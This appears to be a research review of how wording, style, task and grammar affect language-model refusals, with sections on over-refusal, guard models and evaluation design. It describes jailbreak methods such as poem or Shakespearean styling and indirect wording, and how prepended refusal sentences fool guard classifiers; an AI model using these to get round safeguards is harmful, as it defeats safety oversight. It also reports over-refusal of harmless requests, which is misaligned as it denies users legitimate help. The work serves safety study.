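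These figures also count refusals rather than harmful answers. A model that treats the whole input as a reasoning exercise might respond without refusing and still write something harmless. Shaib and colleagues give several examples of harmful answers but don't report how often they occur.

### The same text with different tasks

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) tested the task account more cleanly by keeping the text fixed and changing what the model had to do with it, using 12 tasks and 3,725 prompts. Some tasks were open-ended, such as replying to a text or continuing it. Others had a narrow answer, such as identifying keywords or shuffling words. Whether a model refused a given text depended on the task, and the internal directions associated with refusal differed between tasks.

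The harmfulness of the text alone can't explain this, because the text did not change. But the task affects how much harm an answer could do. A continuation may repeat or extend harmful content, while a list of keywords adds very little. The study treats some refusals of open-ended tasks as defensible for this reason. A model whose refusals depended on the harm of the text and the task together could still be following the clean rule.

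*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports a similar difference for models told to answer as a particular kind of person. The models wrongly refused 14.68% of the time when asked to judge offensiveness, 5.64% when asked to judge politeness, and 1.37% when asked whether one statement follows from another. The offensiveness task also involves more sensitive content, so the difference is weaker evidence that task type matters by itself.

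### Asking for a list or a poem

Many requests specify how the answer should look. "Create a list of healthy snacks" combines a style pattern, "create a list of", with a core request for healthy snacks. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, separated the two parts in 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks. GPT-4o extracted the core using only words from the original request, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. They tested 36 models on the requests with and without the style pattern.

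Of the 36 models, 32 gave harmful answers more often to the full requests than to the cores. Xiao and colleagues call the difference ASR inflation. It was largest in Mistral models and small or negative in Gemma and Llama models. It was not consistently smaller in larger or newer models.

Removing the style pattern can change more than style. A short phrase specifies less than a full request, so a model may respond to it with a general description that a judge would not count as harmful. In some cases the extraction also turned a question into a command. If models refuse commands more readily than questions, this change would explain part of the inflation.

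In a smaller experiment that avoids the extraction problem, Xiao and colleagues selected 50 harmful requests by hand and added six styles to each. All six styles raised the average rate of harmful answers across the 36 models. The increases ranged from 1.5 percentage points for lists to 28.7 for Shakespearean English, with news stories at 13.4. The style instructions were commands, such as "Write a poem to", so replacing a command with a question can't explain the results.

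To look for a cause, Xiao and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. For each request they computed

$$D = \bar{a}_{\text{style}} - \bar{a}_{\text{core}},$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average attention to the words in each part. Models with a higher $D$ tended to have more ASR inflation, with a rank correlation of 0.456. That accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the models' ranks, and the correlation disappeared on two of the seven benchmarks. Researchers also disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge.

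This correlation is the study's result most favourable to the clean rule. Attention weights add up to one, so a model that gives more weight to the style words gives less to the harmful ones. Its harm signal $H$ might then fall below the threshold without any separate rule about style. Running a harm probe on the requests with and without their style patterns would test this.

### Training a model on one style

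Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 harmless requests for lists or poems and tested it on harmful requests in several styles. Fine-tuning made the model less safe in every style, but harmful answers rose most sharply when the training and test styles matched. Adding requests without a style pattern to the training data reduced the effect. It made little difference whether the style instruction came at the beginning or the end.

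After training on "Create a list to", the model also became less safe when harmful requests asked for a list in other words. Requests that shared only the opening word "Create" had a considerably smaller effect. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the style matters more than the exact words. This fits the task account better than a cue from grammar, since "Create a list" and "Write a poem" are both imperatives but set different tasks.

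The experiment can't show whether harm and style combine as a weighted sum or as a product. A familiar harmless style could subtract a fixed amount from the evidence for refusal, or it could reduce the effect of harm. Either would lead to more harmful answers in that style.

One reason released models refuse commands most reliably may be that they have seen enough refusals of plain commands to outweigh the helpful answers, even though ordinary training data consist mostly of answered commands. The list and poem data, by contrast, contained no refusals. Shakespearean English fits this explanation too, because developers probably include few harmless requests for it and even fewer refusals.

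A phrase with no connection to harm can also become a cue for refusal. Kim and Kim added "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every answer in their explanation-only safety data, and the resulting model refused harmless requests more often than one trained on the explanations alone. The cue in this case was in the model's own answers rather than in the requests.

### Repairing the effect with SafeStyle

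Shaib and colleagues did not test a remedy, but Zewe reports in MIT News that they may try adding more varied templates to the training data. Xiao and colleagues tested a similar idea called SafeStyle. When developers fine-tune a model on requests in a particular style, they also add 50 harmful requests in that style, each with a refusal.

The next table shows how training Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 harmless requests in each style changed its rate of harmful answers, in percentage points. The test requests were in the same style as the training data.

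| Style | No safety examples | Safety examples in original wording | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

The middle column helps test the conjunctive rule, under which a model refuses requests that are both harmful and phrased as commands. The original safety examples came from Bianchi and colleagues, who had reworded questions as commands. The styled requests were commands too, so if a model only needed to learn this rule, these examples should have protected it in every style. They were enough for lists and code, but harmful answers still rose by 16.6 points for poems. Using safety examples in the same style as the requests removed that rise.

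Style matching mattered less when the training data contained a mixture of styles. On Dolly-15K, a public collection of varied instructions, harmful answers rose by 41.6 points without safety examples. They fell by 3.7 points with the original safety examples and by 4.5 points with SafeStyle.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the protection carries over to other styles, which the mixed-form experiment did not do. They trained on legal documents and averaged the change in the rate of harmful answers over six styles. The rate rose by 56.3 points without safety examples, but fell by 1.5 points with SafeStyle and by 0.9 with the original examples. A few safety examples can protect a model beyond the style they are written in, but matching them to the training style adds little outside that style.

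SafeStyle had the best average safety rank of the seven methods and a middling rank for the quality of its answers to ordinary requests. Neither measure would show whether the model had started refusing harmless requests that look harmful. SafeStyle also worked on a DeepSeek model trained to reason at length before answering, while Shaib and colleagues tested no reasoning models.

Both studies depend on knowing what a model was trained on. Xiao and colleagues could compare style patterns with training data only for the OLMo models, where the patterns that led to more harmful answers were also more common in the data. The developers of the other 32 models have not published their training data, so outsiders cannot calculate how often a given style or task came with a refusal.

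## Harmless requests that are refused

Safety-tuned models sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as "How can I kill weeds?" This over-refusal conflicts with the rule that refusal depends on harm alone, and also with the rule that a model refuses only when a request is both harmful and worded in a certain form. Either rule can hold only if the model mistakes the refused requests for harmful ones.

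### How innocent phrases become cues

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a training request for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as satisfied customers. Much of this request is harmless, including creating a video, endorsing a product and asking "Can you help me". But the training answer refuses the whole request without indicating which words justified the refusal, so the model can reduce its training loss by linking refusal to any of these harmless phrases. Since "Can you help me" is a polite question, a model could learn to associate refusal with grammatical forms other than the imperative.

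Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, describe more exactly how refusal spreads from one request to another. Training on a refusal of request $x$ changes the model's weights, and that change also affects how the model responds to another request $x'$. As a rough approximation,

$$\Delta P(\text{refuse} \mid x') \propto K(x', x),$$

where $K$ is large if the model's outputs for the two requests depend on its weights in similar ways. Lu and colleagues tracked $K$ during safety fine-tuning for 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless ones that resemble them, and 25 ordinary ones. It stayed high between the harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes, so each new refusal example also made refusal of the look-alikes more likely.

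Safety fine-tuning can make a model more likely to refuse even an ordinary request. While fine-tuning Qwen2.5 1.5B, Lu and colleagues tracked the model's response to a command to describe how a hurricane forms. The request is harmless and contains no alarming words, but the probability of a refusal rose to about 10% in the early and middle phases of training. This is only one request, and the model was still most likely to answer it.

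### Extracting refusal triggers

Xue and colleagues use the term "refusal triggers" for the harmless cues in harmful training requests. To extract them, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each request and rewrite the request to remove the harm, with as few changes as possible. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents out of the cabinet legally and securely. If GPT-4o would not answer the new version, they repeated the extraction.

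They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 8B that other developers had modified to refuse very little. The training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse harmful}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer harmless}},$$

so $\alpha = 1$ means training on refusals alone. The table shows how often the model refused the triggers and progressively looser rewordings of them.

| Harmless request | Before training | $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
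|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100.0% |
| Same content in other words | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100.0% |
| Up to one element dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Any number of elements dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

At $\alpha = 0.2$, rewording a trigger made almost no difference, but removing parts of its content reduced refusals considerably. Refusal therefore seems to depend more on what the request is about than on its exact words. Sentence form probably doesn't explain the decline, at least in the filing cabinet example, where all four versions are commands.

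Xue and colleagues also studied a Llama-2 model trained only on refusals. They gave it harmless requests from Koala, a dialogue collection, and found that its internal activations were more similar to those for the triggers when it refused a request than when it answered. They take this as evidence that triggers act as anchors for refusal. But they measured the activations at the final token, which may already encode whether the model will refuse. Since this model also refused about 95% of the triggers, the similarity could simply reflect the coming refusal.

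### Answering the triggers

To fix this, Xue and colleagues trained the model to answer the triggers as well as to refuse the harmful requests they came from. Each harmful request is then paired with a harmless one that shares most of its content, so content alone no longer predicts refusal. They compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca. The results below are for the modified Llama 3 8B.

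| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Borderline benign JBB-Behaviors requests refused | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Grade-school maths problems refused | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmful JBB-Behaviors requests not refused | 80.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Harmful SORRY-Bench requests not refused | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

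Training on the matched examples caused far less over-refusal than training on Alpaca, but made the model slightly less safe. Xue and colleagues write that over-refusal fell below its level before training, but in this model it ended higher on all five of their tests. The comparison with Alpaca may also make the matched examples look too good. Lu and colleagues trained on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals, and their models refused somewhat over 20% of harmless look-alikes, far below the 96% that Xue and colleagues found. Something about Xue and colleagues' Alpaca training, perhaps the weighting, seems to have made the model unusually prone to refuse.

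A better comparison varied only how closely the harmless training examples matched the harmful ones. The model refused 21.1% of Koala requests after training on the original triggers, and 54.6% and 60.3% after training on two looser versions. Harmless examples evidently reduce these refusals most when they resemble a harmful request in almost everything but the harm.

### Keeping the reason and dropping the refusal

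The answers in the training data matter too. Kim and Kim compared stock refusals with explanations, using 256 harmful requests from Bianchi and colleagues' safety data. They fine-tuned base models on these requests, answered with a stock refusal, the reason for refusing or both, together with 1,024 ordinary examples. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1 8B. XSTest and OKTest contain harmless requests that look harmful, while AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful ones.

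| Safety answers used in training | Harmless requests answered (XSTest / OKTest) | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench / MaliciousInstruct) | Harmful answers, average of four tougher benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence only | 48% / 44% | 3% / 2% | 25% |
| Stock sentence and reason | 39% / 41% | 2% / 2% | 21% |
| Reason only | 71% / 60% | 2% / 6% | 20% |

Dropping the stock sentence also helped Mistral 7B, which answered 75% of the XSTest requests instead of 49%. The apparent loss of safety on MaliciousInstruct may come from the automated judge, because the reason-only rate for Llama was 2%, not 6%, when GPT-5.1 was the judge. With reasons that named the specific act, Llama answered even more of the XSTest requests, 80%, but also gave slightly more harmful answers.

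Answer length does not explain the difference. When Kim and Kim cut the reasons to one sentence, about as long as the stock refusals, most of the benefit remained. The pattern also held for models of 2 to 72 billion parameters and for safety sets of up to 2,048 examples.

A likely explanation is that a model can learn to produce the same sentence every time from any cue that the harmful requests share, but to explain why a particular request is dangerous, it has to process what the request asks for. Repeating one sentence is part of the problem. When Kim and Kim replaced the stock sentence with 15 differently worded refusals and kept the reasons, Llama answered 55% of the XSTest requests, about halfway between the results with one stock sentence and with none.

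To see which words each model relied on, Kim and Kim blanked out one token at a time and measured how much the model's uncertainty about the first word of its response changed. They inspected the most influential words in 79 harmless XSTest requests. For the model trained on stock sentences and reasons, they judged 61% of these words to be risky, 30% meaningless and 9% meaningful. For the model trained only on reasons, they judged 99% to be meaningful. Some of the words counted as meaningless could be markers of sentence form, but Kim and Kim did not sort them by grammar.

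### Putting harmful and harmless requests in the same wrapping

A third approach targets the framing around a request. In *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) placed 250 harmful and 500 harmless requests in the same seven kinds of framing, including fiction, academic research and hypothetical discussion. A model that refused everything framed as fiction would therefore get the harmless fiction examples wrong. For framed requests, the training answer restates the request without its framing, then gives the model's own response to that plain request.

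These wrappers are framings, not sentence forms, although the hypothetical one resembles a conditional. Requests inside the same wrapper can also differ in grammatical form. In the example Wu and colleagues print, the harmful request is a command and the harmless one is a question.

They trained Qwen2.5 7B on several versions of the data and measured refusals of harmful SORRY-Bench requests, disguised or reworded in five ways, and of harmless but sensitive OR-Bench requests.

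| Training data | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.1% | 25.7% |
| Harmful requests only | 38.7% | 65.6% |
| With plain harmless requests | 40.8% | 72.7% |
| With wrapped harmless requests | 43.6% | 76.0% |
| With plain harmless requests, restated in the answer | 47.5% | 52.9% |
| With wrapped harmless requests, restated in the answer | 63.6% | 69.7% |

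Adding wrapped harmless requests without the restatement did not reduce over-refusal on OR-Bench. It should have if the wrapper had become the main cue for refusal, but OR-Bench is a poor test of this because its requests don't come in these wrappers. Its requests are difficult because of their sensitive subjects and wording, which Alpaca's everyday requests would do little to counter. Xue and colleagues' matched triggers address that problem more directly.

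Wu and colleagues reduced over-refusal by adding two penalties to training. For each version $x$ of a request, they computed a score $s(x)$, which is positive if the model favours openings such as "I'm sorry" over openings such as "Sure". They sampled three wrapped versions of the request at a time and added

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) + \gamma \times \begin{cases} \max(0,\ m - \bar{s}) & \text{if the request is harmful,} \\ \max(0,\ m + \bar{s}) & \text{if it is harmless,} \end{cases}$$

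to the loss, scaled by a constant. The first term penalises any change in the score between wrappers, and the second pushes the average score $\bar{s}$ to the correct side by a margin $m$. With both terms, Qwen refused 46.7% of the harmful requests and only 17.4% of the harmless ones. With the variance term alone, it still refused 74.5% of the harmless ones. A model can be perfectly consistent by refusing every version of a harmless request, so making refusal independent of form does not by itself produce the clean rule.

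The low over-refusal rate depended on the model and the settings. With the same two penalties, over-refusal rose from 30.9% to 38.9% in Llama-3.1 8B and from 16.1% to 28.5% in Mistral 7B. Other values of $m$ and $\gamma$ in Qwen gave rates of 29% or more. About 70% of Qwen's average safety gain on SORRY-Bench came from requests written in a simple cipher, where refusals rose from 10.2% to 97.3%. For requests reworded in technical terms, refusals barely changed, from 50.5% to 49.8%. SORRY-Bench contains only harmful requests, so the model may have learned to refuse ciphered text regardless of its content. Results on 15 kinds of attack absent from training are better evidence of generalisation. The average success rate of these attacks across the three models fell from 47.2% to 12.4%.

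### Alarming words and grammar

Kim and Kim's results include a simple example of a lexical cue. After training on stock sentences and reasons, Llama refused both "How do I blow up a house?" and "How do I blow up a balloon?", which have the same grammar. When trained on reasons alone, it explained how to inflate the balloon.

They also tested whether training could turn a particular word into a cue. They used the same 256 harmful requests each time, but added the stock sentence only to answers to requests that contained a chosen word. The other answers gave just the reason. The table shows how many harmless requests containing each word the resulting models answered. The last column gives the average for the four models whose stock sentences were tied to the other words.

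| Word in the harmless request | No stock sentence | Stock sentence tied to this word | Stock sentence tied to another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 83% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 82.5% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 65.5% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88.5% |

Most of the drop for "money" occurred whichever word the stock sentence was tied to, so that part was not specific to "money". Tying the sentence to a word lowered the answer rate by 6 to 16.5 points compared with the last column. Each rate comes from only 50 requests, but all five changes are in the same direction.

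No one has run an equivalent experiment with grammar, pairing the stock sentence with commands in one model and with questions in another. The best evidence of a grammatical effect comes from Klerings and colleagues, who report that Gemma-2 2B refused 25 of the 100 borderline benign commands but only about 8 of the conditionals. The topics were the same in both forms, so they cannot explain the gap. But a conditional may sound less threatening because it is hypothetical.

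Over-refusal also depends on features of a prompt that are neither alarming nor grammatical. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, models asked to judge offensiveness refused more often when the prompt did not insist on an answer. Without such an instruction, Llama-3 8B refused 54.64% of the time. A prompt that demands one of a few fixed answers directly discourages refusal, however the model interprets the content.

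### Which accounts allow over-refusal

Words that push towards refusal fit most easily into a weighted sum. If $c_k$ is 1 when a request contains cue $k$ and 0 otherwise, the model refuses when

$$aH + bS + \sum_k w_k c_k > \theta.$$

A harmless request can then pass the threshold if it contains enough cues, even though its harm signal $H$ is low. Under the strict conjunction, no number of cues can make up for a lack of harm. The soft conjunction is more flexible, but it still can't account for a word that promotes refusal independently of harm.

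A defender of the clean rule or the conjunction can reply that words like "shoot" raise $H$ itself, and that the model refuses because it wrongly judges the request harmful. Kim and Kim did not measure $H$, but their experiment makes this reply less convincing. Their five models differed only in the placement of the stock sentence. All five trained on the same harmful requests and learned to decline every one, so they had the same evidence about which requests were harmful.

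Zhao and colleagues found more direct evidence against the reply when they compared activations at the end of the instruction. The activations for harmless requests that their models refused were still similar, on average, to those for other harmless requests. But the comparison did not identify which words or sentence forms caused the refusals.

Goyal and Daumé found in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that steering a model to reduce over-refusal mostly preserved its refusals of plainly harmful requests but weakened them under adversarial prompts. This would be expected if refusal depends on a weighted sum of evidence and the steering removed evidence that had been compensating for a weak harm signal.

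## How far refusal can be relied on as a safeguard

Safety benchmarks usually contain each harmful request in a single wording, so a model with a high refusal rate can still answer many of the same requests when they are worded differently. Guard models, which check requests or answers separately from the main model, catch some of what the main model fails to refuse, but wording affects them too.

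### What a test on one sentence form certifies

In the retraining experiment by Klerings and colleagues, the Llama model trained only on refusals of commands gave no harmful answers to 100 harmful commands, with ten tries each. If a fraction $x$ of similar commands would get a harmful answer within ten tries, the chance of seeing none in 100 commands is $(1-x)^{100}$, which falls below 5% once $x$ exceeds about 3%. The test therefore supports an upper limit of about 3% on the share of similar commands that would succeed with the same judge and number of tries.

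It is almost no help with the overall rate. Suppose commands make up a share $w$ of the harmful requests a model receives, and $A_{\text{imp}}$ is the attack success rate for them. The overall rate $A$ can then be anywhere in the range

$$w A_{\text{imp}} \;\le\; A \;\le\; w A_{\text{imp}} + (1-w).$$

If half of the harmful requests are commands, a model that refuses every harmful command could still comply with anywhere from 0% to 50% of all harmful requests.

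The next table compares that model with the one trained on mixed sentence forms. The averages and the ranges in the last row are calculated from the published rates for each form.

| ASR@10 | Trained on commands only | Trained on mixed forms |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | 0% | 23% |
| Average of the eight forms | 41% | 11.5% |
| Worst form | 85% | 23% |
| Success in at least one form | 85% to 100% | 23% to 92% |

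A developer who tested only commands would choose the commands-only model, which does far worse on every other measure. The average suits users who don't choose their wording strategically, but it gives each form an equal weight, and real users probably don't use the forms equally. If the requests that are not commands are spread evenly over the other seven forms, the two models break even when

$$47.3\,(1-w) = 23\,w + 9.9\,(1-w),$$

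or $w \approx 0.62$. The commands-only model is therefore safer if more than about 62% of harmful requests are commands.

An attacker can pick the worst form, or try all eight. The success rate $U$ of someone who tries all eight depends on whether the same requests fail in each form:

$$\max_f A(f) \;\le\; U \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_f A(f)\Big).$$

The mixed model's eight rates add up to 92%. Its $U$ could be anywhere from 23%, if refusal fails on the same requests in every form, to 92%, if it fails on different requests in each. Klerings and colleagues don't report $U$, so the mixed model's protection against a persistent attacker could be fairly good or very poor.

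### What a test suite should report

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured this union directly. The researchers wrote each of 370 harmful requests in five ways: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They sent every version to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

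No rewording was the most dangerous for every model. Only six of the 20 comparisons with the original wording were statistically significant, and in most of those the rewording led to fewer harmful answers. But different requests got harmful answers in different wordings. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to 14.9% of the original requests and had no higher rate on any rewording, yet 27.8% of the requests got a harmful answer in at least one of the five versions. On average, testing one version found 53% of the requests that failed in any version, and testing three found 85%.

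Testing more versions of a request also gives refusal more chances to fail by luck. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to two of the models, at the setting that makes answers least random, and found no new failures. Luck would matter more at the settings Klerings and colleagues used. For a fair comparison, eight sentence forms tried ten times each should be compared with the command tried 80 times.

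These results look much milder than the past-tense finding. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 6.2% of the indirect questions, while Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported 57% for a single attempt in the past tense. But the requests, wordings and judges all differed, and Zhou and colleagues counted only answers with operationally useful content. They found that only 82.4% of the indirect questions kept the original intent. None of their rewordings changes grammar alone, and they say "syntax-only restructuring" still needs to be tested.

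A useful test suite would report the rate of harmful answers for each form, the average with its weights, the worst form, and the share of requests that get a harmful answer in at least one form. It would also need enough requests. With 100 requests per form and no harmful answers, the upper confidence limit on the rate for all eight forms at once is about 5%, because it has to allow for eight chances to be wrong.

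Refusals and harmful answers should be counted separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused the indirect questions less often than the original requests (61.6% vs. 71.4%), but it also gave harmful answers to them less often (7.3% vs. 14.9%). A developer who counted only refusals would have concluded that the indirect wording made the model less safe.

The suite should include harmless requests in the same forms. Zhou and colleagues found that 6% to 18% of harmless XSTest requests, depending on the model, were answered in the original wording but refused in at least one other. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that over-refusal benchmarks mostly score each prompt by itself. This measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, but groups of paraphrases are needed to show whether a small rewording would reverse the decision. If a developer has trained on varied forms,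 the suite should also include forms absent from the training data.

### Deep alignment and circuit breakers

Neither of the two existing defences that Klerings and colleagues tested was designed for changes of grammar.

Deep alignment extends refusal training beyond the opening words of an answer. In Gemma-2 9B, it narrowed the gap in attack success rate between commands and the worst sentence form only from 25 points to 19. This six-point change is within sampling error, which is about 11 points for 100 requests if we treat the two results as independent. Klerings and colleagues give only the size of the gap, so deep alignment may have lowered the attack success rate for every form without closing the gap.

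In the two circuit-breaker models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and Mistral 7B, requests in sentence forms other than commands mostly drew ordinary refusals instead of triggering the breakers. Ordinary refusals also prevent harmful answers, but the breakers seem to add the least protection for the forms on which ordinary refusal is weakest.

Klerings and colleagues conclude that neither defence solves the problem, but they publish no attack success rates for the circuit-breaker models, so the conclusion is hard to check. They also found that these models refused more borderline benign requests. The paper that introduced circuit breakers had measured over-refusal on ordinary conversations, which is an easier test.

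### Guard models and indirect wording

A guard model is a classifier that labels a request or an answer as safe or unsafe. Placing one in front of a chat model helps most if it catches the requests the chat model would answer. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested this by writing 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness (blunt, direct and indirect) while keeping the intent the same. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, complied at least once in eight tries with 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

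Gemma refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer wording. Two automated graders compared the answers with the original request, and both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344, so the softer wording did not simply make the requests milder.

Karne set each guard model to flag 1% of ordinary harmless requests. The table shows how often four of the guards flagged the harmful requests. The last two columns, calculated from Karne's figures, show the share of all indirect requests that Gemma answered and the guard missed. The first gives the share expected if Gemma's errors and the guard's were independent, and the second gives the actual share.

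| Guard model | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Flagged among indirect requests that Gemma answered | Answered and missed, if independent | Answered and missed, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 4% | 45% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 26% | 32% | 39% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 47% | 24% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 55% | 22% | 24% |

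Llama Guard 3's low detection rate on indirect requests is a bigger problem than the overlap in errors. Even if the errors were fully independent, it would have let through nearly as many of these requests.

Combining several monitors did not help much. Karne also tested three monitors that use Gemma's activations instead of the text. Of the 21 pairs among the seven monitors, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. When limited to flagging 1% of harmless requests, all seven together missed 184 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone.

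Karne varied how explicit the requests were, not their grammar, although an indirect wording such as "how might one go about" changes both. Across the 344 requests, the softer version that Gemma answered was on average 3.8 standard deviations closer to harmless than the blunt version, measured along the model's harmfulness direction. These lost refusals could therefore fit a rule that refusal depends on harm alone. Klerings and colleagues, by contrast, used a probe and found little change in harm recognition between sentence forms. A conditional may also make a request less explicit, so some of its effect on refusal could come from a weaker harm signal.

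*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found a similar weakness with ordinary paraphrases. In six guard models, rewording reversed 36% to 75% of confident "unsafe" verdicts, letting those requests past the guard, but fewer than 1% of confident "safe" ones.

Training can reduce the dependence on wording, but the harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests at all three levels of explicitness. The guard then caught 98% of the indirect test requests that Gemma answered, up from 24%, but it also flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording. When the training data also included harmless requests at all three levels, the guard caught 89% and flagged only 1.1% of the harmless indirect ones. Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones from OR-Bench, instead of a balanced set, can teach the guard to treat indirect wording as safe, because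 many of them are indirect. A chat model trained on varied harmful requests may likewise need harmless requests in the same forms.

### Refusal phrases that mislead guard models

Guard models that check answers have a different weakness. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined the training data for WildGuard, the classifier that Klerings and colleagues used as a judge. Of 21,286 answers to harmful requests, 10,651 contained a refusal, and all of those were labeled harmless. A classifier trained on this data could learn that any answer with a refusal phrase is safe.

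Feng and colleagues added a refusal sentence to the start of each of 282 harmful answers, leaving the harmful content unchanged. For 37.7% of the answers, at least one of three refusal sentences changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless. Three neutral sentences did so for only 0.7%, so adding text does not by itself explain the change. WildGuard had classified only 67.4% of the original answers as harmful, so the refusal sentences reversed more than half of its correct verdicts.

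Other guards were less vulnerable, with rates of 6.0% for the larger Qwen3Guard and 6.4% for the larger Llama Guard 3. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe answers, such as explanations and offers of other help, had rates of about 5%, close to their rates for neutral sentences. Feng and colleagues also reduced WildGuard's rate from 37.7% to 2.9% by permanently switching off 8.6% of its attention heads and MLP neurons, which left its ordinary accuracy about the same.

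In any study where a guard model decides whether an attack succeeded, a model that apologises and then gives the harmful information anyway could be judged safe. Klerings and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer was labelled both compliant and harmful, and refusal phrases can reverse either label. When the phrases came first, WildGuard relabelled 51.5% of the harmful answers from compliance to refusal.

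If WildGuard misses the same share of harmful answers in every sentence form, the true attack success rates are higher than the published ones, and the gaps between forms are usually larger too. The comparison between forms is unreliable only if the share differs. Suppose models often apologize before giving a harmful answer to a command, but seldom before giving one to a conditional. WildGuard would then miss more of the harmful answers to commands, and part of the published gap would come from WildGuard's errors. Klerings and colleagues' small hand check can't rule this out.

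The deep alignment result is especially likely to be affected by judging errors, because that training teaches a model to start a harmful answer and then refuse. When Feng and colleagues put the refusal sentence at the end of a harmful answer, WildGuard's verdict changed for 19.6% of the answers in one test set and 59.4% in another. The small improvement in Gemma-2 9B might therefore be partly due to judging errors. Feng and colleagues inserted the sentences themselves, so it is unknown how often models write such mixed answers on their own. Researchers could estimate the effect by removing refusal phrases from a sample of answers and judging them again.

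### Written policies and safe completions

A developer can also train a model to reason about a written safety policy before it decides whether to answer. In principle this should make sentence form less important, because a policy describes what people may ask for, not how they phrase it. The best evidence on wording comes from a guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a policy supplied to it. In Karne's test, it flagged 76% of blunt requests and 59% of indirect ones, the smallest difference in the test. It still missed nearly half of the indirect requests that Gemma answered.

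Reasoning alone does not reliably make chat models refuse harmful requests, since the o1 models gave harmful answers to requests phrased in the past tense. No published study seems to have tested all eight sentence forms on a chat model trained to reason about a written policy.

OpenAI's safe-completion training scores the answer itself, so a harmful answer would get the same low reward whether the request was a conditional or a command. This removes one reason for a model to look for cues in the request, but the reward can only correct answers to requests that appear in training. If those are mostly commands, the model may still handle conditionals badly.

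Yuan and colleagues compared safe completions with refusal training in a controlled experiment, using two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other respects, and found similar patterns. This design isolates the effect of the training method well, but not the effect of sentence form.

### Frontier models in late 2026

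Developers of the most capable models no longer rely on refusal alone. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a combination of model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

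*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much refusal can happen outside the main model. It screened six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with 7,664 harmful and harmless prompts. For Claude Opus 5, an input classifier blocked 794 of the prompts before they reached the model, and the model itself refused another 790. Other models had few such blocks or none. A user who sees only that a request failed may not know whether the model or the classifier stopped it, so a test of refusal should count classifier blocks and model refusals separately.

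These classifiers also block harmless requests. Of the 794 prompts that the classifier stopped, 517 came from sources that label them benign. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments in text, four Claude models refused 41% to 80% of the items, nearly always with a notice about restricted cyber content. *GlobeBench* is not a safety test, so many of these refusals were probably unnecessary.

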